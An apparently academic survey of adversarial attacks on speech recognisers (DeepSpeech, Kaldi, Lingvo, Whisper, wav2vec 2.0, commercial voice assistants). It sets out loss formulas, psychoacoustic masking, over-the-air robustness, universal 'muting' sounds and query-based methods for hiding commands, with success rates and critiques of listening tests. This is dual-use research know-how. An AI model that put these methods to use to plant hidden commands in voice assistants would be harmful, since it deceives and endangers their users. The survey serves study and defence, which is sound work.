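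If the recogniser starts out correct, $\hat y$ equals $y$ and the loss is zero, so the attacker has to supply a wrong transcript. Cisse and colleagues used "Forty Two" for every recording in their speech experiments. The error rate of "Forty Two" is constant for any one recording, so it changes the length of the gradient but not its direction. It would therefore not affect an attack that uses only the gradient's sign, such as FGSM. The rest of the gradient pushes the recogniser towards "Forty Two" and away from the correct transcript, so the results are weak evidence that including the error rate helped.

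The target was a CTC recogniser modelled on DeepSpeech 2, with a WER of 12% on LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook recordings. The attack covered all 2,620 test segments:

| Budget | WER, CTC loss | WER, Houdini | Character error rate, Houdini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 20% | 46.5% | 4.5% |
| 0.1 | 29.8% | 66.5% | 6.5% |
| 0.2 | 51% | 85.4% | 9.2% |
| 0.3 | 68% | 96.1% | 12% |

The network reads spectrograms, so these budgets probably limit spectrogram values and aren't comparable with limits on audio samples. Houdini did much more damage than the CTC loss at every budget, but even at the largest budget only about one character in eight was wrong, as the last column shows. One attacked transcript began "i great sinkt" where the speaker had said "a great saint".

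Cisse and colleagues used the same loss, Houdini, on two image tasks whose scores also lack a gradient. One network located the joints of a person in a photograph, and 100 iterations of the attack cut the share of correctly placed joints from 89.4% to 0.57% with Houdini and to 24.12% with the training loss. The other labelled every pixel of a street scene, and halving its score took a perturbation about 30% smaller with Houdini than with the training loss. In targeted attacks on the street scenes, forcing a chosen labelling took nearly the same average change with both losses (0.0392 with Houdini and 0.0389 with the training loss).

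Targeted attacks on speech mostly failed. The output moved towards the attacker's sentence only when that sentence sounded like the original, and even then the two didn't match. When the target was "a green thank saint frenzier", the recogniser's output was "a green thanked saint fredstus savia".

### Writing a chosen sentence

Carlini and Wagner removed this restriction a year later. For a recording $x$ and a target sentence $t$, they look for the change $\delta$ that solves

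$$\text{minimise } \|\delta\|_2^2 + c \cdot \ell(x+\delta, t) \quad \text{such that } \mathrm{dB}_x(\delta) \le \tau$$

The loss $\ell$ is the CTC loss for the target, and $c$ sets its weight relative to keeping the change small. The limit $\tau$ starts high. The attacker lowers $\tau$ each time the optimiser finds a change that produces the target, and stops when the optimiser finds none.

The decibel measure compares the largest value in the perturbation with the largest value in the recording:

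$$\mathrm{dB}_x(\delta) = 20 \log_{10} \frac{\max_i |\delta_i|}{\max_i |x_i|}$$

If the loudest sample in a recording is 10,000 and the largest change the attack makes to any sample is 282, the ratio is 0.0282. Its base-10 logarithm is -1.55, and multiplying that by 20 gives a distortion of -31 dB. Each further drop of 20 dB makes the perturbation ten times smaller.

Carlini and Wagner altered the first 100 test recordings in Common Voice, Mozilla's collection of volunteers' speech, to make DeepSpeech transcribe them as wrong sentences, with ten random targets for each recording. Every attack produced the exact target. The mean distortion was -31 dB, with 95% of cases between -15 and -45 dB, or about 18% to 0.6% of the recording's peak. Each example took about an hour on a single graphics card, or a few minutes when the card processed ten at once. FGSM could garble a transcript but couldn't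 produce a chosen one. As its single step grew, the loss fell at first but soon levelled off, because the feature extraction and recurrent layers make the response far from linear.

The CTC loss wastes some of the perturbation. If the target is "ABCD" and the recogniser already writes "ABCX", the loss still rewards making the "A" more like an "A". Carlini and Wagner therefore added a refinement that starts from a successful attack, reads off which letter each frame now produces, and fixes that labelling $\pi$. Each frame $i$ then has its own loss:

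$$\ell_i = \max\left(\max_{t' \ne \pi_i} f(x)^i_{t'} - f(x)^i_{\pi_i},\ 0\right)$$

Here $f(x)^i_t$ is the network's output for letter $t$ in frame $i$. (The published formula has the two terms reversed, which contradicts the explanation beside it.) Once the wanted letter has the highest output in a frame, the loss there is zero and the attack stops optimising that frame. Each frame also has its own weight $c_i$, so a letter that is hard to produce no longer forces a large change everywhere.

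The refinement lowered the mean distortion to -38 dB, less than half its previous amplitude, but the refined attack works reliably only against a greedy decoder. A beam-search decoder often outputs a transcription close to the target but not identical to it.

Each extra character in the target adds about 0.1 dB to the distortion needed. DeepSpeech outputs at most one character for each of its 50 frames per second, and a target that filled every frame needed distortion of -18 dB. Making it transcribe clips of classical music as speech took distortion of -20 dB and four times as many iterations. Silence was the easiest target, and distortion below -45 dB could make the recogniser output nothing. Carlini and Wagner think this partly explains why longer recordings are easier to attack, since the attacker can silence the sounds that don't fit the target and keep those that do.

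A little random noise destroys the basic adversarial examples. Making them survive such noise raised the distortion by about 10 dB, and making them survive MP3 compression raised it by about 15 dB. MP3 compression has no useful gradient, so Carlini and Wagner used the straight-through estimator, which also works for attacking binary neurons. They computed the backward pass as if compression left the sound unchanged.

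### Hiding the change under louder sounds

A loud sound can make a quieter one at a nearby frequency inaudible. A 60 dB tone at 1,000 hertz raises the level at which people begin to hear other tones around 1,000 hertz, but hardly affects distant frequencies. The masking threshold is this level, calculated for every frequency at every moment of a recording. MP3 encoders use it to determine which sound data to discard. An attacker can use it to decide where to put a perturbation, which can be fairly large if it stays below the threshold.

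*Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding* (Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues, 2018) attacks Kaldi, a widely used speech toolkit, with perturbations limited by the threshold of human hearing. Kaldi's network estimates which small unit of sound each frame contains, and a graph search then combines these estimates with a dictionary and a grammar to find the words. As with CTC, many timings give the same sentence. The attack first uses a Kaldi routine called forced alignment to find the timing at which the target sentence best fits the original sound. It then changes the waveform step by step, scaling down the gradient at frequencies where the perturbation is close to the limit. A setting $\lambda$ lets the perturbation exceed the hearing threshold by a chosen number of decibels.

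Schönherr and colleagues tested each part of the method on 70 recordings of sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*. The error rate below compares the transcript with the attacker's sentence, so a low rate means the attack succeeded. The last column shows how far, on average, the change rose above the threshold.

| Version (500 iterations) | WER against the target | Excess over the threshold |
|---|---|---|
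| No threshold, evenly spaced timing | 1.43% | 11.62 dB |
| Threshold with $\lambda$ = 20, evenly spaced timing | 64.29% | 7.04 dB |
| Threshold with $\lambda$ = 20, forced alignment | 36.43% | 5.49 dB |

The threshold made the attack quieter but much less accurate. Better timing recovered some of the accuracy and reduced the noise further, but more than a third of the words in the last row are still wrong. With up to 5,000 iterations, the attack produced the exact sentence in 98 of 100 attempts on speech with $\lambda$ = 40. The worst result was 91 of 100, on music with $\lambda$ = 0. With 500 iterations, a ten-second recording took less than two minutes on an ordinary processor.

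Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, applied masking to Lingvo, an attention-based recogniser. Lingvo has no frame labels, so the attacker doesn't need to choose a timing and can use the ordinary training loss for the target sentence. Qin and colleagues compute the masking threshold in three steps:

1. Cut the recording into overlapping windows of 2,048 samples (128 milliseconds) and measure the power at each frequency.
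2. Find the maskers. These are peaks that a person could hear in a quiet room and that are the loudest within half a Bark, a unit of frequency that follows human hearing.
3. Let the effect of each masker fall off on both sides of its frequency, and combine these slopes with the threshold in quiet.

If $\theta_x(k)$ is the resulting threshold at frequency $k$, $\bar p_\delta(k)$ the power of the perturbation there, and $N$ the window length, the penalty is

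$$\ell_\theta = \frac{1}{\lfloor N/2 \rfloor + 1} \sum_k \max\{\bar p_\delta(k) - \theta_x(k),\ 0\}$$

If the threshold at some frequency is 40 dB, a perturbation of 46 dB adds 6 to the sum and one of 38 dB adds nothing.

Minimising this penalty from the start worked badly, because it is hard to push a large perturbation under the threshold while also fooling the network. Qin and colleagues therefore split the attack into two stages. The first leaves out the penalty and takes signed gradient steps within a per-sample budget, shrinking the budget as long as the attack succeeds. The second drops the budget and minimises the network's loss plus $\alpha$ times the masking penalty. It raises $\alpha$ every 20 iterations if the recogniser outputs the target, and lowers it every 50 iterations if the recogniser doesn't.

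The attack made Lingvo transcribe the attacker's target sentence for all 1,000 LibriSpeech recordings tested. Each target was about as long as the original sentence. Without the attack, Lingvo transcribed the whole sentence correctly for only 58.6% of the recordings.

These examples all failed once simulated echo was added. To make them sturdier, Qin and colleagues generated 1,000 virtual rooms with different dimensions, echoes and microphone positions, and minimised the expected loss over the rooms:

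$$\text{minimise } \mathbb{E}_{t \sim \mathcal{T}}\left[\ell_{net}(f(t(x+\delta)), y)\right] \quad \text{such that } \|\delta\|_\infty < \epsilon$$

Here $t$ turns a clean recording into what a microphone in one of the rooms would pick up, and $y$ is now the target sentence. Athalye and colleagues' averaging over random versions of a network rests on the same idea. The attack first finds a change that works in one room, then allows a slightly larger one and requires it to work in several at once. In 100 new simulated rooms it gave these results:

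| Recording | Exact transcripts | WER |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered speech | 31.37% | 15.42% |
| Attack without simulated rooms | 0% | – |
| Attack with simulated rooms | 62.96% | 14.45% |
| Attack with simulated rooms and masking | 49.65% | 22.98% |

In the attack rows, a transcript counts as exact if it matches the target. All the rooms came from the simulator used to create the attack, and Qin and colleagues acknowledge that their examples did not fully work when played through a real loudspeaker.

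### One sound for many recordings

All these attacks need a new perturbation for each recording, so the attacker must have the recording in advance. A universal perturbation is a single sound that works on recordings the attacker has never heard. Neekhara, Hussain and colleagues built one for DeepSpeech in *Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Speech Recognition Systems* (2019) by adapting a method from image research.

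Their algorithm goes through 5,000 training recordings one at a time. If the current sound already ruins the transcript, it moves on. If not, it takes signed gradient steps that raise the CTC loss of the original transcript, adds the resulting change to the sound, and clips the total to the budget. The finished sound lasts about nine seconds, and the attacker cuts it or pads it with silence to fit each recording.

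The attack is untargeted, but Neekhara and colleagues set a demanding standard for success. The edits needed to turn the old transcript into the new one must exceed half the length of the old one in characters. Houdini's average of 12% would fall well short. On recordings that played no part in training, the results were:

| Budget per sample (of 32,768) | Mean distortion | Success |
|---|---|---|
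| 100 | -41.86 dB | 56.13% |
| 200 | -35.84 dB | 80.47% |
| 300 | -32.32 dB | 89.06% |
| 400 | -29.82 dB | 88.24% |

Random noise with the same maximum size did far less damage. At about -32 dB, the adversarial sound is nearly as loud as Carlini and Wagner's perturbations. It makes the recogniser output nonsense for almost any recording, whereas each of theirs produces an exact target sentence from one known recording.

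### Newer recognisers

DeepSpeech, Kaldi and Lingvo are now outdated targets. Whisper stops transcribing when it produces a special marker that ends the transcript, and a single sound can exploit this across recordings. In *Muting Whisper*, Raina, Ma and colleagues (2024) trained a 0.64-second sound that makes this marker the most likely first token. The attacker plays the sound before the speech rather than over it. Each of the eight Whisper models tested had its own sound, and the models wrote nothing for 97.8% to 99.7% of LibriSpeech test recordings. A random sound of the same length had no effect. The attack failed mostly on long recordings, and even then the transcripts were much shorter than usual.

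Carlini and Wagner had also found silence the easiest target, but a CTC model stays silent only if it outputs a blank or a space in every frame. To silence Whisper, an attacker has to cause only one wrong decision, at a point known in advance.

Raina and colleagues limited the sound's amplitude to 0.02, where 1 is the loudest value a recording can hold. Wong and Shen (2025), in *Whisper Smarter, not Harder*, found that quieter sounds work against two small English-only Whisper models. At an amplitude of 0.005, the attack silenced one model on 95% of recordings and the other on 80%. Shortening the sound to about 0.4 seconds also weakened the attack only slightly. Filtering out high frequencies weakened it more, and a cut-off between 6,500 and 7,000 hertz had the largest effect. Most of these results come from a single training run, on Whisper's smaller models.

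Another common target is wav2vec 2.0, which reads the raw waveform rather than hand-designed features and learns from unlabelled speech before training with CTC. In *Hearing the Unspoken*, Xie, Cullen and colleagues (2026) attacked a large version whose WER on LibriSpeech is about 2%. They wanted an attack on live speech, where the attacker can't know what the speaker will say next. Their system transcribes the opening seconds, uses a language model to predict how the sentence continues, and feeds the audio and the prediction to a network that generates a three-second perturbation. They trained that network with full access to the recogniser.

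The system raised the WER to at most 35.6%. This figure assumes the perturbation starts with no delay, but generating it took 0.6 seconds on average. With a delay of half a second or a second, the WER was between 11% and 21%. These figures also count words outside the three-second window, so the error rate inside it was higher.

For comparison, Xie and colleagues ran PGD on the same window with the whole recording available, and it reached only 12–17%. The generated perturbations obeyed the same limits and did more harm, so PGD missed them and can't have been near a ceiling for gradient attacks, although Xie and colleagues describe it as one. Khalil and colleagues found a similar shortfall when they compared FGSM with exact search on binary networks. The 12–17% is therefore weak evidence of how robust wav2vec 2.0 is to an attacker with full access.

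In *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network*, Protopopov (2026) combined Carlini and Wagner's optimisation with masking and more than 700 simulated rooms, then played the result through a portable speaker to a laptop. The best version produced the exact target in 4 of 10 playbacks, and a version without masking never did. Protopopov concludes that masking made the attack stronger, which is surprising because masking constrains the perturbation, but the longer optimisation may be the real cause. The unmasked attack stopped as soon as it worked in every simulated room, after about an hour, while the masked one ran for 11.5 hours. Listeners could still hear the perturbation as noise, and stronger masking would have taken more computing time than Protopopov had.

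### Listening tests

The decibel figures above don't show whether people would notice an attack. Carlini and Wagner's measure uses only the highest peak of the recording and of the perturbation. The earlier recording has a peak of 10,000 and a perturbation of 282, which gives a distortion of -31 dB. If the speaker pauses, leaving only room noise at 50, that figure stays the same, but the perturbation is 15 dB louder than the noise during the pause. Frequency also matters, since a perturbation of the same strength is harder to hear when the recording has a louder sound at a nearby frequency.

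Three of the studies asked people to listen:

| Study | Listeners | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cisse and colleagues | About 100 | Hear A, B and X, and decide whether X is A or B | 53.73% correct |
| Schönherr and colleagues | 22 | Write down the words | WER of 12.59% on originals and 12.61% on attacked speech |
| Schönherr and colleagues | 30, of whom 3 excluded | Rate sound quality from 0 to 100 | Masked attacks above unmasked ones, usually below the original |
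| Qin and colleagues | 80, of whom 3 excluded | One of three comparisons | Masked attacks much harder to notice than unmasked ones |

Cisse and colleagues' claim that the 53.73% in the first test isn't significantly different from the 50% expected from guessing is doubtful. They played each of 100 samples to at least nine people. If those 900 or more answers were independent, chance would produce a gap that large only about once in 40 tests. The samples also came from the smallest perturbation limit in their experiments, 0.05, where the attack reached a WER of 46.5%. The 96.1% came from a perturbation six times larger, so the listening result doesn't apply to that attack.

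Schönherr and colleagues' transcription test measured only what listeners could understand. The listeners, none of them native English speakers, wore headphones in a soundproofed room and understood attacked speech as well as the original. Nobody made out the hidden command, even when hearing the perturbation alone. This is good evidence that a bystander won't understand the command, but it doesn't show that the perturbation is inaudible, since people can follow speech through audible hiss.

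In the quality test, which dealt with the hiss, listeners scored an original and several attacked versions against each other without knowing which was which. The original nearly always got 100 points. Masked attacks scored significantly higher than unmasked ones, but they often scored above 80 in only one of the nine sets, a recording of birdsong. Most masked attacks were therefore audible in a direct comparison, though a real victim could seldom make one.

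Qin and colleagues varied how much help listeners got. They recruited the listeners online, and each did 20 tasks of one kind. For comparison, some samples were attacks made with Carlini and Wagner's method, using the same target sentences.

| Question | Unaltered audio | Masked attack | Carlini and Wagner's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does this recording contain noise? (share answering yes) | 19% | 23% | 66% |
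| Which of the two sounds more natural? (share choosing the original) | – | 66% | 82% |
| Are these two recordings identical? (share answering yes) | 85% | 76% | 24% |

People who heard one recording on its own rarely noticed the masked attack, and the four-point gap from unaltered audio wasn't statistically significant. But if the participants were split evenly, only about 26 answered each question, too few to rule out a small real difference. When listeners also had the original, they told the two apart 66% of the time, clearly better than chance, so masking doesn't make the perturbation inaudible.

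The more robust attacks for simulated rooms did much worse in listening tests. With masking, 83% of listeners heard noise, and without it, 100% did. Only 6% heard noise in unaltered audio, down from 19% in the earlier test, probably because the other samples were obviously noisy. The same clean speech can therefore get quite different scores depending on the other samples in the session, which makes percentages from different listening studies hard to compare.

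Newer work often relies on a calculated figure. Xie and colleagues, who used no human listeners, argue that limits on individual samples track hearing poorly, and they limit the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) instead. It compares the total energy of the recording with that of the perturbation:

$$\mathrm{SNR} = 10 \log_{10} \frac{\|x\|_2^2}{\|\delta\|_2^2}$$

At their setting of 20 dB, the perturbation has a hundredth of the energy of the speech. *TransferBreaker* (2026), a study of fine-tuned recognisers, likewise treats the SNR as controlling how noticeable an attack is. But energy measures also leave out masking. In Schönherr and colleagues' experiments, relaxing the threshold by 20 dB gave a better SNR than enforcing it strictly (21.76 against 19.38 dB), but the strict version exceeded the threshold by less, and listeners rated it slightly higher on average.

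*Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026) attacks Whisper by altering speech features and resynthesising the sound. It finds no noticeable loss of quality on three automatic scores. These scores estimate how good a recording sounds on its own, which is closest to Qin and colleagues' question about noise. They don't show whether a listener who knows the original would hear a difference.

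## Attacks by query, by loudspeaker and on commercial speech services

An attacker who can't compute a recogniser's gradient can still try many small changes to a recording and keep the ones that help. Alzantot, Balaji and Srivastava (2018) did this in *Did you hear that?* with a genetic algorithm, a search method that imitates natural selection. They attacked a small network that classifies one-second recordings as single words, such as "yes", "stop" and "left", with 90% accuracy. The search begins with a group of copies of one recording, each with random noise in some of its samples. It favours the copies for which the network assigns the highest probability to the attacker's chosen word, mixes them in pairs to make the next group, and occasionally adds new noise.

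Alzantot and colleagues took 50 recordings of each of ten words and tried to make the recogniser mistake each one for each of the other nine words. The noise they added changed only the lowest 8 of the 16 bits in a sample, so no sample moved by more than 255 on a scale that runs to 32,768. Of the 4,500 attempts, 87% succeeded within 500 rounds, and the median time was 37 seconds.

They then asked 23 people to label successful examples. Of the 1,500 labels, 89% were the original word, 0.6% the attacker's word and 9.4% some other word. They report no figure for unaltered recordings. Volunteers had made the recordings, and some may have been hard to understand even without the added noise, so the noise may have changed fewer than 11% of the labels. The listeners weren't asked whether they heard noise.

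A classifier of this kind is a much easier target than a full recogniser. It chooses once per recording from about a dozen labels, and the attacker can see from its probabilities after every step whether the search is getting closer. A full recogniser that uses 26 letters and the space has about 4 × 10²⁸ possible outputs of 20 characters. To produce a particular one, the attacker has to get the right sounds in the right order, and the result must then survive a decoder and often a language model that favours ordinary sentences. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Commercial Speech Platforms with Minimal Information* (Zheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) reports that a later attack on DeepSpeech, which combined genetic search with gradient estimation, succeeded only 35% of the time, with around 300,000 queries. That attack also needed the network's raw output scores, which many commercial services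 don't return.

### Playback through air

Alzantot and colleagues fed their files straight to the network, whereas a voice assistant receives sound through a microphone. *A Modularized Approach to Study the Security of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes how sound weakens with distance, overlaps with delayed reflections from nearby surfaces, mixes with other noises and picks up electronic noise from the microphone.

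Echo can change the relative strength of different frequencies. Suppose a microphone picks up a sound directly and again 5 milliseconds later at half the strength, because the echo has travelled about 1.7 metres further. A 400-hertz tone completes two cycles in that time, so the echo reinforces it and makes it 1.5 times as strong. A 300-hertz tone completes one and a half cycles, so the echo partly cancels it and halves its strength. An attack may need the two tones to be equally strong, but the 400-hertz tone now arrives three times as strong as the other. Echo changes ordinary speech in the same way, but recognisers tolerate this better because they have usually trained on speech recorded in rooms.

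Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *CommanderSong*, ran an early loudspeaker trial. They had full access to Kaldi and altered songs so that its network would find the sequence of sound units in a spoken command. To prepare for playback, they added random noise during the search:

$$\min_{\mu} \|g(x+\mu+n)-b\|_1, \qquad |n| \le N$$

Here $x$ is the song, $\mu$ is the change to it, $n$ is the random noise and $N$ is the noise limit. The function $g$ returns the units to which the network assigns the highest probability, and $b$ is the sequence for the command. A change that depends on exact sample values fails once the noise is added, so the search has to find one that works despite the noise. Qin and colleagues later used simulated rooms for the same purpose.

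Yuan and colleagues played the songs in a meeting room, 1.5 metres from a phone that recorded them for Kaldi. They measured success as the share of a command's words that Kaldi recognised correctly, not the share of commands it recognised in full. Across two commands and three loudspeakers, the success rate ranged from 60% to 96%. It depended heavily on the loudspeaker. For one command, the rate was 60% with a laptop and 96% with a portable speaker.

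The examples made for playback needed far larger changes. For the same two commands, the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) was about 15 dB when Yuan and colleagues fed the audio directly to Kaldi, but below 2 dB in the playback versions. The perturbation in the playback versions had roughly 70% of the song's energy, more than 20 times the proportion in the direct versions. In a survey of 204 people, between 15% and 28% noticed something abnormal in the direct versions, depending on the type of music, and about 65% did in the playback versions. Nobody made out any word of a command. Many listeners blamed the loudspeaker or the radio for the noise, so an audible attack may still not arouse suspicion.

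The songs had some effect on recognisers other than Kaldi. Two products from iFLYTEK, a large Chinese speech company, recognised "open the door" and "good night" every time. For "airplane mode on", one scored 66%, presumably because it recognised two of the three words, and the other scored zero. DeepSpeech recognised none of the commands.

### Voice assistants on sale

In *Devil's Whisper*, Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2020) set out to attack voice assistants without access to their models. They sent synthetic speech to each provider's transcription service and used the results to train a small surrogate model that imitated the service on the commands of interest. Each surrogate took about 1,500 queries. They then altered songs to carry the commands, adjusting each song alternately against the surrogate and a larger Kaldi model unrelated to the target. As one song was adjusted, Amazon's transcription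 of it changed from "I don't" to "notification" and then to the intended "clear notification".

The table shows how many of the ten commands had at least one example that worked in October 2019. The middle column covers attacks made without a surrogate trained on the target's answers.

| Target | Without the surrogate | With the surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Google transcription, phone-call model | 10 | 10 |
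| Google transcription, command model | 0 | 10 |
| Microsoft Bing transcription | 2 | 10 |
| IBM transcription | 3 | 10 |
| Amazon transcription | 1 | 4 |
| Google Assistant | 4 | 10 |
| Google Home | 4 | 9 |
| Microsoft Cortana | 2 | 10 |
| Amazon Echo | 0 | 10 |

The surrogate made a large difference but wasn't enough alone. When Chen and colleagues trained another surrogate on more than three times as many queries and used it without the Kaldi model, only one of four commands worked on Google's command model. Attacks using two general models with no training on Google's answers also succeeded with one of four. Amazon's low transcription score may not reflect resistance to attack, because the service also transcribed some of the plain synthetic commands incorrectly.

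The results for the last four targets rest on a lenient definition. An example counted as successful if the device carried out the command at least twice in no more than 30 plays. An example that worked one time in ten would pass that test about 82% of the time, and the attackers could try several examples per command. A smaller comparison from July 2019 is more informative about single plays. Chen and colleagues played eight commands ten times each, with the loudspeaker 5 to 15 centimetres from the device:

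| Recording | Commands carried out (of 80 plays) |
|---|---|
| Plain synthetic speech | 80 |
| Songs from *CommanderSong* | 0 |
| Song mixed with speech, at about the same SNR as the attack | 9 |
| *Devil's Whisper* attack | 46 |

The plain speech shows that the devices were working. Hiding a quiet voice under music isn't enough, as the mixtures show. Their nine successes all came from one command. The mixtures generally needed a much louder voice to work about as often as the attack, and 43% of listeners could then recognise more than half the command after one hearing. No listener could do so with the attack, although about two-thirds heard noise in it.

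### Attacks on feature extraction

Most recognisers begin with similar hand-designed signal processing, whatever network follows it. Abdullah and colleagues point out in their survey that an attack on this stage therefore depends less on the particular model.

Abdullah, Garcia and colleagues (2019), in *Practical Hidden Voice Attacks against Speech and Speaker Recognition Systems*, made use of what the processing discards. A Fourier transform describes each frequency by a complex number $a + bi$, which records both its strength and its phase (its position in the cycle). The usual features keep only the strength:

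$$\sqrt{a^2+b^2}$$

The values $3+4i$ and $5+0i$ both have a strength of 5, so the recogniser treats them as identical even though they describe different waves. Reversing a short stretch of sound also changes the wave but leaves the strength of every frequency the same. Doing this to each short stretch of a recording makes it sound rough and broken, so a person may hear only noise while the recogniser receives nearly the same features as before.

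Abdullah and colleagues took recordings of short commands such as "open the door" and distorted them as much as they could while each system still recognised them. They tested ten speech recognisers and two systems that identify speakers, and seven of the twelve were proprietary. For every system, they found a distorted version of each phrase that worked, usually with fewer than ten queries if the system was proprietary. When played from a loudspeaker one foot away, 16 of 20 recordings worked on five commercial recognisers. The Kaldi model transcribed none of the first set it was given, so they used less distorted versions.

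They didn't test whether people could understand the recordings. They relied instead on established research on hearing, arguing that a small listening study would add little to it. That research gives good reason to expect that people would struggle, but it doesn't show how often someone would catch a two-word command. The recordings are also too heavily distorted to be adversarial examples in the usual sense of slightly altered inputs.

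They also claim that the attack doesn't depend on hand-designed features, because it worked on Mozilla's DeepSpeech. But DeepSpeech does use such features, as Abdullah, Rahman and colleagues (2019) state in *Hear "No Evil", See "Kenansville"* when describing their own tests. It is therefore still unknown whether the attack would work on a recogniser that reads the raw waveform, such as wav2vec 2.0.

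The Kenansville attack is designed to do the opposite, spoiling the transcript while keeping the speech clear. It removes the weakest components of the sound, which people hardly notice but recognisers seem to rely on. A search of at most 15 queries then finds the smallest removal that still causes an error. The paper's title comes from one result, in which a recogniser transcribed "no evil" as "Kenansville", the name of a town in Florida.

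Abdullah and colleagues tried this on the 1,000 most common English words and five recognisers, including two of Google's models and one of Facebook's. Every recogniser eventually got at least 85% of the words wrong at a level of distortion the researchers considered understandable. Disturbing a single speech sound, lasting about 31 milliseconds, could also cause errors in the words after it. They estimate from the similarity of the transcripts that one such change would make Facebook's recogniser get seven of the next ten words wrong, and Google's standard model two.

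In a telephone listening test, 61 people transcribed a conversation with some parts altered. They were right 98% of the time on unaltered speech and 90% on altered speech. Abdullah and colleagues call this difference insignificant because its p-value, 0.024, is above the threshold of 0.01 they had set beforehand. It would be significant at the more common threshold of 0.05. People understood most of the altered speech, but the claim that the attack has no effect on them is too strong.

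Signal-processing attacks have produced noise-like audio with a chosen transcript and clean-sounding audio with a garbled one, but never clean-sounding audio with a chosen transcript. The hidden-voice attack gets its chosen transcript by starting with a recording of the command and preserving the features that the recogniser uses. The Kenansville attack damages those features but doesn't control the resulting transcript. To make a recogniser transcribe ordinary speech or music as a particular sentence, an attacker has to steer the features towards that sentence, which requires a gradient, a surrogate or a long search.

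### Searching with only the transcript

In their 2022 study of why attacks on speech seldom transfer, Abdullah and colleagues wrote that query attacks had not succeeded against real recognisers. The hidden-voice and Kenansville attacks both used a few queries to commercial services, so the statement makes sense only if it refers to searches for audio that produces a chosen transcript and still resembles the original. Even under that reading, *Devil's Whisper* is a partial exception because it used queries to train a surrogate. Occam, an attack that Zheng and colleagues published in November 2021, is a direct counterexample.

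Occam uses only the final transcript, so an attacker can't tell whether the search is making progress until the transcript matches the target. Decision-based attacks therefore usually start from an input that already produces the wanted output and move it towards the innocent one, as long as the output stays the same. This is harder for speech because a recording can contain nearly 100,000 samples that affect one another. Occam divides the samples into smaller groups, searches for improvements in each group in turn, and adjusts the grouping as it goes.

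Zheng and colleagues tested their Occam attack with ten commands on each of five commercial services, from Google, Microsoft, Alibaba, Tencent and iFLYTEK. All 50 attacks succeeded. Every attempt with five simpler decision-based methods also succeeded, which suggests that success comes largely from the starting point. The size of the final perturbation is therefore a better measure. Occam reached an average SNR of 14.4 dB, compared with 6.2 to 8.5 dB for the simpler methods. Its perturbations had about 1/27 of the energy of the original recording, while those of the best simpler method had about 1/7.

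The statement is wrong as a general claim, though a narrower version holds. Occam used 30,000 queries on most services and 10,000 on Google's. With five-second recordings, 30,000 queries would amount to more than 40 hours of audio, which a provider could limit or notice. The search also requires a service that accepts files and returns text, and Apple offered no such service for Siri. The sample is also small. All ten commands succeeded, but if they were a random sample, the true success rate could still be about 70%.

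Zheng and colleagues used no queries in their attack on assistants that can't be queried in this way. They used a Kaldi model to build the features of a spoken command into music, then played the result 15 centimetres from five assistants. Within three plays each, 26 of 50 commands worked, compared with 10 of 50 for a simple mixture in which the command was louder. After one hearing, 37 volunteers recognised about 6% of the attacks and 86% of the mixtures.

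### When the service changes

A successful trial on a commercial product is strong evidence that the product was vulnerable on that day, because the sound passed through the real microphone, filters, model and language processing, including any unannounced defences. A failure is much harder to interpret, because outsiders can't see which part stopped the attack.

In January 2019, Chen and colleagues fooled Siri with seven recordings they had made for other assistants, but by July the recordings no longer worked. Apple may have updated the model, but Chen and colleagues suspect that it had made Siri ignore speech over music, because Siri responded to only one of eight plain mixtures of music and clearly spoken commands. That would block the attack without making the recogniser itself more robust. Six of the ten musical attacks by Zheng and colleagues worked on a later version of Siri.

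Comparisons between papers have the same weakness. *Devil's Whisper* succeeded with all ten commands on Google's command model in October 2019. When Zheng and colleagues repeated the method for their 2021 paper, it worked for five of ten commands on Google and eight of ten on Microsoft. Google and Microsoft may have changed their models, but Zheng's team also prepared its own training recordings and may have used different commands. Nobody can rerun the original test, because the 2019 versions are no longer available to outsiders.

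These trials date from 2018 to 2021, so their success rates can't be applied to the recognisers that the same companies run now. The undated project page for *EvilHarmony* presents attacks on Alibaba's cloud service in English and Chinese, on six services in English, and through a loudspeaker. Anyone can judge from its selected recordings how noticeable the attacks are, but not how often they succeed. The comparison by Chen and colleagues is a better model for future trials. They played the attack, the older songs, the simple mixtures and plain speech to the same devices, all in July 2019, so a change in the service between tests is unlikely to explain the differences.

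## Why targeted speech attacks seldom transfer

Most of the attacks on commercial services needed thousands of queries or a surrogate trained on the service's own answers. An adversarial recording made on one recogniser usually fails on another, at least when the attacker wants it transcribed as a chosen sentence. In their 2020 survey, Abdullah and colleagues measured how often transfer fails under conditions that should have favoured the attacker. They trained nine copies of DeepSpeech on the same LibriSpeech recordings with the same settings, changing only the random seed, which determines the network's starting weights. They then used Carlini and Wagner's method to hide eleven phrases, such as "open the door" and "turn off all the cameras", in 98 test recordings that every copy had transcribed correctly.

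The attack produced 17,243 recordings that fooled the surrogate, but none put the target phrase among another copy's ten most likely transcripts. Using the same seed for every copy didn't help. PGD did no better, although it produced more than 239,000 recordings that the surrogate transcribed as the target phrase with a confidence above 0.9.

These totals overstate the sample size because they include many versions saved during the same attack, and 98 recordings and eleven phrases allow only 1,078 combinations. Still, if 1% of the combinations had transferred, there would have been about eleven successes instead of none. Both attack methods worked on DeepSpeech itself, so this is a failure of example transfer, not method transfer.

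Abdullah and colleagues then made the task as easy as they could. A recogniser can rank several transcripts for any recording. If the best one is "Mary had a little lamb", the runner-up might be "Mary belittled a lamb". They used these near misses as targets:

| Target | Transfer at low confidence | Transfer at high confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Second most likely transcript | 6.5% | 40% |
| Third most likely transcript | 3.0% | 31% |

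High-confidence examples contain more distortion and lie further past the boundary between the two transcripts, so they are more likely to stay on the target's side if the boundary is slightly different in another copy. Most of them still failed, even though the target differed from the original by only a word or two.

Abdullah and colleagues attribute the poor transfer to the graphics cards used for training, which introduce small random differences that give each copy different decision boundaries. This explains why two copies trained in the same way aren't identical, but not why the differences reduce transfer so much, since separately trained image classifiers also differ and adversarial examples often transfer between them.

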